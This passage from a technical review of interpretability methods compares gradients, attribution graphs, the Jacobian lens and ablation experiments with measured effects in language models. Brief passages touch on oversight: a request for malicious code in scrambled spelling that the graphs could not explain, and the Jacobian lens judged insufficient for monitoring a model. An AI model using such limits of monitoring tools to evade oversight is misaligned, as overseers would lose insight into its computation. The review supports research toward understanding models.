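Each part responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and produces one direction in its output, u_c. A matrix can be split into such parts in infinitely many ways. To choose one, the researchers train a second network to estimate how important each part is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training favours decompositions in which few parts matter at any token and removing the rest barely changes the model's output.

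Removing any combination of the parts judged unimportant has to leave the model's output unchanged. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a search that only removes them together would discard both, although the model uses each one. Bushnaq and colleagues prevent this by setting each part to some strength between its estimated importance and 1. They choose some strengths at random and others adversarially, to damage the output as much as possible. This makes it harder for the search to arrive at the kind of misleading circuit Drori described.

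They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts were in use, and on average only 205 of these mattered at any one token.

| Parts in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 |
| Less important parts at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

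The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the parts marked as important leave out a good deal. An adversarial search for the most damaging strengths also changed the output, which differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence after 20 steps and by 25 after 160 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but not necessarily a perfectly robust one, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in circuits that the model is not using.

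The decomposition made some weights easier to read. The researchers calculated how strongly each query part interacts with each key part at different distances between tokens, using only the weights and whether each part's activity is usually positive or negative. One pair interacted strongly at short distances in several heads, which suggested that it directs attention to recent tokens. Removing that pair's query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect. The researchers thus correctly predicted the effect of an intervention from the weights, but the parts they analyzed came from a method trained on ablations.

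A small circuit can miss much of what affects the model's prediction. A circuit of 14 parts correctly predicted a closing angle bracket when the researchers removed everything else, but it failed completely when an adversary set the strengths of the other parts. Two of the 14 still mattered in the original model, where removing both lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.046.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model. They changed the output direction of a part that is active at the start of emoticons to favour the letter "o", so that the model would produce surprised faces. The edit worked, but it changed some other predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects in nearby text but more in the rest of the dataset. The researchers chose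 emoticons because a few parts seemed to handle them almost exclusively, so the result does not show how often such an edit would succeed.

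## Jacobians and gradients compared with measured effects

Unlike a virtual weight, a derivative depends on the model's activations on a particular input. But it describes the effect of a very small change, and the interventions it would replace usually make large changes.

### One gradient, or the average of many

Suppose a component has the activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the second prompt, and Y is the output the experimenter wants to explain. Activation patching measures Y(a′) − Y(a). A Taylor expansion writes the same effect as

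Y(a′) − Y(a) = Y′(a) · (a′ − a) + ½ Y″(a) · (a′ − a)² + …

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. The estimate is exact if Y is linear between a and a′, and it gets worse as Y curves more or the change grows. When two components change together, the full expansion also contains products of their changes, but the sum of their separate estimates omits these products.

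Saturation, where a function's curve becomes almost flat, is the best-known way for the estimate to fail. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At an input of 6, its output is 0.998 and its slope is only 0.0025. If an experimenter sets the input to 0, the gradient estimate of the change in output is 0.0025 × −6 = −0.015, but the output actually falls to 0.5, a change of −0.50.

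Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the straight path from a to a′:

estimate = (a′ − a) · average of Y′ along the path

At inputs of 5, 3 and 1, the sigmoid's slopes are 0.007, 0.045 and 0.197, which average 0.083. Multiplying this average by −6 gives almost exactly the true change. In the opposite direction, the single gradient is too large instead of too small.

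| Change of input | True change in output | Single gradient | Integrated gradients, three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 | −0.497 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.498 | 1.5 | 0.497 |

With enough points, integrated gradients always gives the true effect of changing one component, but repeating the calculation for every component takes more computation than patching them. Moving all the components along the path at once takes less, but then the method's completeness property guarantees only that the scores add up to the total effect, not that each score is right. For example, let Y = A · B, with A and B both at 1. Setting either to zero lowers Y by 1. If both fall to zero together, the average slope for each is ½, so each gets a score of −½. These scores correctly add up to the effect of removing both, but each is half the effect of removing one. A single gradient taken at the starting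 values gives the correct effect of −1 for each.

### Recovering the causes of a time series

Gradients have done well at recovering which variables influence which in simulated data. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict the next values of several variables that affect one another after a delay. They prove that, under certain conditions, variable j directly influences variable i after a delay of ℓ steps exactly when

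average of (∂ log p(x_i at time t, given the past) / ∂ x_j at time t − ℓ)² > 0

where p is the true probability of the next value. Squaring prevents positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, and averaging over the data helps with saturation. In the gating network described earlier, the derivative for A is 0 when G = 0 and 5 when G = 10, so the average is positive as long as G is sometimes high.

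The conditions rule out hidden variables that create false dependences, influences within a single time step, delays longer than the transformer's input, and routes whose effects cancel exactly. In practice, Wang and colleagues used a modified gradient and kept the highest-scoring inputs for each variable. This method recovered the simulated links at least as well as established methods such as Granger causality across a range of settings, including nonlinear links and long delays.

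These results compare the gradients with the process that generated the data, not with interventions on the transformer, so they cannot show that a gradient predicts the effect of overwriting one of the transformer's activations. The criterion also covers only whether a link exists. An estimate could meet it perfectly and still be wrong about the link's strength by a factor of thirty, as the sigmoid's gradient is.

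### Gradients compared with ablations

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) directly tested estimates from attribution patching in a 104,448-parameter, two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann replaced the activation of each of ten components with its average over the dataset and compared the resulting change in loss with the estimate. The experiment covered five copies of the model trained from different random seeds. A smaller test used the six blocks of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters.

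| Model | Correlation of single gradient with measured effects | Correlation of integrated gradients with measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, five copies | −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11, 0.59 | above 0.9995 in all five |
| Pythia-70m | 0.05 | 0.98 |

McCann describes the gradient estimates as anti-correlated with the measured effects in three of the five copies. With only ten components, however, a correlation weaker than about ±0.63 could plausibly be due to chance, so the results are better evidence that the estimates were useless than that they were systematically backwards. For Pythia-70m, the sizes are more informative than the correlation, because the estimates were 10 to 100 times smaller than the measured effects.

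McCann's explanation is that gradients become small and noisy once training has converged, so the dropped terms of the Taylor expansion dominate. Saturation at the output probably also contributes in the bracket model, which McCann trained to near-perfect accuracy. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the difference between the predicted probability and the target probability, which is close to zero when the model is confident and correct. Using the difference between two logits as the outcome would avoid this source of saturation.

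The near-perfect scores for integrated gradients reveal little about the models because McCann moved one component at a time, and completeness guarantees a match in that case, as the paper notes. Each estimate also used 32 points along the path to reproduce what a single ablation measures. A harder test used the scores from one copy of the bracket model to predict the effects of ablations in the other copies, after aligning their internal coordinates. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

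### Repairs to the gradient

Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP*, which makes two corrections to attribution patching. When nearly all of a head's attention is on one position, the softmax saturates much as a sigmoid does, so AtP* recalculates it exactly for the changed queries or keys and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. The second correction is for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect is −0.7, but the gradient puts the indirect effect at −0.99. The estimated total is then 0.01 instead of 0.3, and the search misses the component. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and averages the absolute results. This makes it harder to overlook such a component but produces more false positives, which later patching has to remove.

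Another group of repairs comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for dividing credit for an output among a network's parts. These repairs change the rules of the backward pass, for example by replacing an activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For tanh at an input of 3, the slope is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.33. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 0.995. The ratio predicts this drop exactly, while the slope predicts a drop of 0.03. But if the input only falls from 3 to 2, the output drops by 0.03, while the ratio predicts 0.33 and the slope 0.01. The modified gradient is therefore better at predicting the effect of removing an input than the effect of changing it modestly.

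Jafari and colleagues found in 2025 that such gradients estimate patching effects in language models better than ordinary ones. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, built on that result but found that the modified gradients still produce serious errors. They wanted to make a model perform a task, such as translating from English to French, by changing a few individual numbers, or units, in the outputs of its attention heads. They ranked the units by multiplying each unit's modified gradient by its average change in activity when the prompt contains worked examples. Then they tested units from the top 16 in Llama 3.2 3B, one at a time and in pairs.

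Some of these units lowered the logit of the correct translation, although the estimate had ranked them among those that would raise it most. Effects did not grow in proportion to intervention strength, and units in different layers interacted. Ernst and colleagues therefore adjust the set of units step by step, re-estimating the effects after each change. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 1 to 64 units was usually enough to make the model do the task. The gradient was more useful for choosing the next step of a search than for predicting the result of a whole intervention.

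### What the benchmark measures

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares methods for finding the components behind a behaviour. Each method ranks a model's components or the links between them. The benchmark then keeps the top k at their original activations, gives all the others their activations from a second prompt, and calculates

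faithfulness(k) = (D_k − D_0) / (D_all − D_0)

Here D is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. The benchmark covers 12 task-model combinations, with models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, report an average score of 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Their method learns the ranking by running partial interventions. Every component has a score, s, and each training step draws a random number k. The component's output is then a blend:

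output = m · (its own value) + (1 − m) · (its value on the second prompt), with m = sigmoid(s + c)

The constant c makes the values of m add up to k. A backward pass adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer, and training covers all values of k at once. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of this training is a form of integrated gradients. With further steps, the scores can reflect how components work together.

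The MIB benchmark removes many components at once, so the effects of combinations matter. If two units are interchangeable, patching either one alone has no effect, so both score zero, as they do with single lesions. A good ranking must still keep at least one of them. This helps explain how the learned ranking could beat all the methods that Arora and colleagues tested, including actually patching each component on its own. A high MIB score is therefore not evidence that a method accurately estimates the effect of patching a single component.

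A higher score also does not always mean a more faithful circuit. A circuit that matched the intact model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components produced, on average, a logit difference several times larger than the whole model's, which can happen when a method leaves out components that reduce the difference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness can rise far above 1. They also note that the score depends mainly on large circuits, so even a random ranking earns about 0.25. They added a second measure, which counts how often a circuit still gives the original answer a higher logit than the alternative and gives small circuits more weight, and their method did well on it too.

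### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of the model to make the links between its units linear, rather than repairing the gradient. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the outputs of all the MLPs, then put its features in place of the MLPs to form a replacement model. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. It chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions.

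To study one prompt, the researchers make two further changes. They add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original run. The result reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on that prompt. The input to each feature is now simply a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution from feature s to feature t is

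edge = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activity of s and w_st is a derivative that adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, without passing through another feature. Within the replacement model, this derivative holds for changes of any size. An attribution graph shows these edges after the researchers remove those that matter least to the output.

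For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of selected features' activity in the original model. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

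To calculate influence over several edges, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each unit so that they sum to one, and add up all the routes as in the recurrent network described earlier. The absolute values stop routes from cancelling. In the network where B = 0.9A and Y = A − 1.1B, this calculation would give A an influence on Y of 1, the highest possible, although removing A changes Y by only 0.01. The score measures how much a unit takes part in the computation, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing it.

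Even so, the scores predicted measured effects fairly well. Influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the activity of the second. Influence on the logits also predicted ablation effects better than direct edges or the features' activity did.

A stricter test was to make the same change in the replacement model and the original, then compare all the resulting changes. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the replacement model does not.

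### What frozen attention hides

What a head draws from one position is A · v, the attention share times the value vector. A change upstream can affect both, and the contribution then changes by

A · Δv + ΔA · v + ΔA · Δv

An attribution graph treats attention weights as fixed, so it omits any effect a feature has by changing them. Suppose removing a feature lowers a head's attention to a position from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing the vector the head reads from that position, which has length 2. The length of that position's contribution to the head's output falls from 1.8 to 0.2, but the graph shows no effect of the feature through this head.

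Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". A head presumably attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. In another example, the model has to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases in which this omission made the graph essentially useless.

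Their perturbation experiments also kept attention patterns at their original values, so they can confirm effects that travel through the frozen heads but can't detect effects that work by redirecting attention. Measuring how much the graph omits would require letting the patterns change. The ACC++ method described earlier does trace the causes of a head's attention, but only direct effects on the attention shares.

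The graphs have two other omissions, both unrelated to attention. First, error terms have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. For a request for malicious code written in scrambled spelling, the graph represented the scrambled words almost entirely with error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Second, the graphs show only active features. If the model answers a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features, those features do not appear unless an analyst already suspects them and adds them.

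### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian can also serve to decode a single activation instead of tracing a path through the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find out which words an activation makes a model inclined to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate the average Jacobian

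J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at or near the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and all pairs of positions within them. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

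This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so treats the intermediate layers as if they used the same coordinates as the last layer.

The Jacobian for one prompt reflects both an activation's general tendency to bring up a word and how the activation affects the output in that particular text. Averaging over many unrelated texts keeps the general tendency. For example, if adding one unit along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 5 in a tenth of all texts and has no effect in the others, the average effect is 0.5, which doesn't match the effect in any of the texts. A high lens score therefore means that an activation tends to make the model produce a word in some circumstances, but it does not predict the activation's effect in a given prompt.

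*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, includes a reproduction with the open model Gemma 3 4B. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. The reproduction covers one prompt and involves no intervention.

### Swapping and removing what the lens finds

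Each token has a direction in the residual stream, given by its row of W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to swap one concept for another. If an activation contains three units of the "spider" direction and none of the "ant" direction, the swap gives it three units of "ant" and none of "spider", and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6.

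On 50 questions that required a similar unspoken step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the "8" direction. To check this, the researchers compared swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, so it must have acted on an earlier step.

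They also tested whether the same swap works across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Exchanging France for China, for example, should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as it was for numbers.

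These swaps show that lens directions can change an answer, but other representations of the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived concept directions without the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6 to 15% of the variance. They ran two experiments, one in which the model named an item it had been told to think of and one in which it answered two-step questions.

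| Direction swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens direction | 88% | 60% |
| Part reproduced by lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens directions held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers prevented it from changing the lens directions in later layers. The remainder seems to have worked mainly by causing those layers to write the concept in the form the lens can read.

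A broader test removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, except those for tokens the model was already likely to produce next. Removing them over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but barely changed performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

### Present in the lens but not in use

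The most useful test of whether the lens can replace interventions used eight passages that never named their own language. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a sentence in another language. An intervention that swapped Spanish for French changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The lens readings were similar in all four tasks, and only the intervention showed that two of the tasks did not depend on what the lens read.

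The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, and swapping them changed the model's answer. An empty reading is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the information or isn't using it.

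Gurnee and colleagues describe several limitations of the lens. It has directions only for single tokens, so it splits "prompt injection" into two words and may miss concepts that have no short name. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to one another. Some readings make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, either because those layers contain nothing for the lens to read or because the average Jacobian fits them badly. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on what the lens shows. They consider it useful but not sufficient for monitoring a model.

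### Reading and changing come apart

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared the Jacobian lens with two other methods on Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they wrote five prompts containing the same falsehood in different forms. The model gave a wrong answer to 29 of the 125 prompts. It was most vulnerable when a question took the falsehood for granted, such as "How many inhabitants does London, the capital of France, have?"

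For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the true answer was among the top ten tokens in layers 19 to 29, first with the Jacobian lens and then with the logit lens. They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to distinguish true premises from false ones. Then, on the 25 prompts where the true answer had appeared in the Jacobian lens's top ten, they removed directions from the residual stream in those layers while the model answered again. They removed the direction of the false answer for the two lenses, and the direction used to tell true from false for the probe. The last column gives the number of new answers that contained the correct name, according to an automatic check.

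| Method | Wrong answers where it detected the truth | False alarms on 20 prompts with true premises | Correct name after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 of 29 | not measured | 13 of 25 |
| Logit lens | 21 of 29 | not measured | 12 of 25 |
| Linear probe | 14 of 29 | 5 | 0 of 25 |

Two human raters, who did not know which direction the researchers had removed, accepted 11 of the 13 answers as real corrections and judged that the intervention had made 3 of the 25 answers worse. Removing a random direction corrected no answers, and neither did removing the direction of the true answer, although that changed 12 outputs. The corrections therefore did not come from merely disturbing the network.

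The probe is the clearest example of information that is readable but not useful for changing behaviour. It distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy at layer 10, its best layer, yet removing its direction changed only 3 of the 25 outputs. However, the researchers removed that direction only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was about 61%. Also, removing the direction for "London" makes that word less likely, while the probe's direction represents a general distinction that does not favour any name. The result shows that this probe's direction did not help correct the answers at those layers, but leaves open whether the model used the distinction in earlier layers.

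The study also lacks a baseline for the two lenses' detection rates. A question about the capital of France might put "Paris" among the top ten tokens simply because the words are related, even if the model has not detected the false premise. The study does not count how often other related names reach the top ten, so 25 out of 29 may overstate how often the model represented the correct answer as correct.

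The Jacobian lens and the logit lens did about equally well at changing answers in Minerva-7B, but Gurnee and colleagues found a clear advantage for the Jacobian lens. On two-step questions, removing Jacobian-lens directions changed the Claude models' output about twice as much as removing logit-lens directions. The choice of layers may explain the difference. In Sonnet 4.5, the lenses differ most in the first half of the network and become increasingly similar after about 60% of its depth, the point at which Davide and Collovà began to intervene in Minerva-7B.

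## What interventions themselves can get wrong

Researchers have judged attention patterns, weights and Jacobians by how well they agree with the effects of ablation and patching. Researchers can measure these effects exactly, since the model's weights, the text and the substituted value determine its output. Interpreting them is harder because removing one component changes what the others do and may put the model in a state it never enters in normal use.

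### Components that make up for a loss

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could still do a task without the attention heads that seemed to carry it out, because other heads took over. McGrath and colleagues gave the first full account of this self-repair, which they called the Hydra effect. They studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays.

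One study compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token with the total effect on that logit of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. This ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers, so the researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller.

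To find out why, they measured the direct effects of all later layers again after each ablation and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

Most of the compensation came from two kinds of change. A later attention layer often contributed more, as layer 20 did after attention layer 18 was ablated. The late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6. At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes that followed an ablation.

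Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random units, teaches models to cope with missing parts. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head made the correct token more likely.

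Part of this comes from the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream. The new factor, S′, is then smaller, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose a logit is 10, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the head is ablated. If S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, even though no other component has responded to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

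Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, one of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons often offset a tenth or more of a head's direct effect. Attention heads can do the same. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the self-repair on GPT-2 Small's best-studied task to two heads that suppress tokens the model is already likely to predict.

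The balance between these mechanisms shifts with the amount of damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more. With twenty or more heads removed, these increased contributions were at least twice as large as the release of suppression. Repair also occurred in Pythia-410M when the researchers stored the heads' weights with only four bits of precision, which damages heads without deleting them, so self-repair is not just an artefact of deletion.

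### Backups that single ablations miss

In the task from Wang and colleagues described earlier, the model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Three heads in GPT-2 Small are mainly responsible for writing the correct name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the logit margin between the correct name and the other one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads but held the eight backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

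Removing the three main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The first result therefore understates how much the main heads matter, and ablations in the intact model understate how much the backups matter. The two interchangeable units in the Shapley example had the same problem, since removing either one changed nothing.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score built from these three can tell them apart. In such cases, a gradient calculated in the intact model can't reveal the backup that a single ablation misses. The weights do distinguish the two heads, because they determine what the backup will do once the main heads are ablated, but finding the difference may require calculating the model's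 response to that ablation.

Testing combinations of heads soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and more than nine quadrillion groups of eleven, the number of main and backup heads in this circuit.

Gong and colleagues avoid the search by starting from a set of heads the analyst already considers important. They ablate every other head twice, once with the important set intact and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablation grows. With 141 candidates, this takes 284 forward passes per prompt. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablations and 67% for the best gradient method that used only the intact model. A gradient method that compared the same two conditions also reached 94%. Removing other groups of three heads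 that did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

The method needs a good starting set, and it had one here because the circuit was already well known. Its scores were less informative elsewhere. In 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Choosing the replacement value

The result of an ablation also depends on what the experimenter puts in the component's place. Rushing and Nanda compared three common replacements for a head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. The table shows how often each ablation made the final normalisation amplify the rest of the residual stream.

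| Replacement for the head's output | Share of tokens with amplification |
|---|---|
| Output on unrelated text (resampling) | 91% |
| Average output | 99% |
| Zero | 100% |

Replacing an output with zero also tends to change the length of the residual stream vector more than other replacements do. For another head, in the last layer of the same model, this sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. Only normalisation could have caused the increase, because no later component could respond. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed.

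Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three choices on one scale. They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. The models had to judge whether each statement was true. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect on this verdict. For such a neuron, the dose that corresponds to a replacement value v is

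dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is the neuron's activation on the original statement, a′ is its activation on the partner statement and m is the average of the two. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

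The true and false statements themselves produce doses of 1 and −1. Setting the neuron to zero produces a dose of −4, which pushes it far past "false" instead of making it neutral. For a pair with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, the same zero is a dose of −8. Setting the neuron to zero throughout a dataset therefore applies different doses to different pairs. The neuron's average over the dataset is a better-centred replacement value, but it has the same problem when a pair's two activations are close together.

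Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution followed a nearly straight line:

contribution = own part + γ · dose

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the first neuron's signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at new doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

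The researchers conclude that self-repair is a fixed opposition, already present in the intact model, which an ablation only releases. This would explain why it looked erratic to Rushing and Nanda, whose ablations changed the model by an uncontrolled amount on every token. The evidence covers one task and one token position, and the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". It also does not rule out backups in the ordinary sense, because a head that supports the answer in the intact model, and supports it more after the ablation, has a negative slope too.

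Using only the weights, the researchers compared the direction that the first neuron writes with the directions that each later component reads. This alignment predicted the ranking of the slopes by size, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 within the four models. It does not predict a slope's sign or exact value, so an experimenter could use it to decide where to look for compensation but not to correct for it.

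### States that no input produces

A replacement value can come from real text and still produce an unnatural state. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching coordinates eventually produces unnatural states for nearly every shape the natural states might form. They also tested three popular kinds of intervention on real models, and all three shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

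The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. It can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its three ReLU units computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is silent on every natural input. The experimenter calculates the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now has an output of 0.5, the other two units are at zero, and the network answers "A". The experiment seems to confirm that the added vector is how the network represents the class, but the answer came entirely from a unit that plays no part in recognising A.

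In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives "A" in some contexts and a third class, C, in others. Testing the patch on only one kind of prompt would miss this.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training an intervention with a penalty for moving patched states away from natural states with the same meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the patched states closer to the natural distribution without making the intervention less accurate. They warn that a smaller shift lowers but does not eliminate the risk of activating a normally silent unit.

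Experimenters can also check for unnatural states directly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 kept 91 to 110% of their original length, about the same range as the natural variation between trials. Patching one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next restored none. Both patches disturbed the activations about equally, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly compares each ablation in an image model with meaningless disturbances of the same size. Compensation in that model depended on what the ablated block had computed, and the size of the change could not account for this dependence.

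A more radical solution is to allow only states that some input can produce. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, changes the input gradually until the chosen neurons fall silent, and lets the network compute everything else. At each step, the input x moves according to

dx/dt = J⁺u

where J is the Jacobian of the chosen neurons with respect to the input, u lowers their activations at equal rates, and J⁺ is a pseudoinverse that selects the smallest suitable change to the input.

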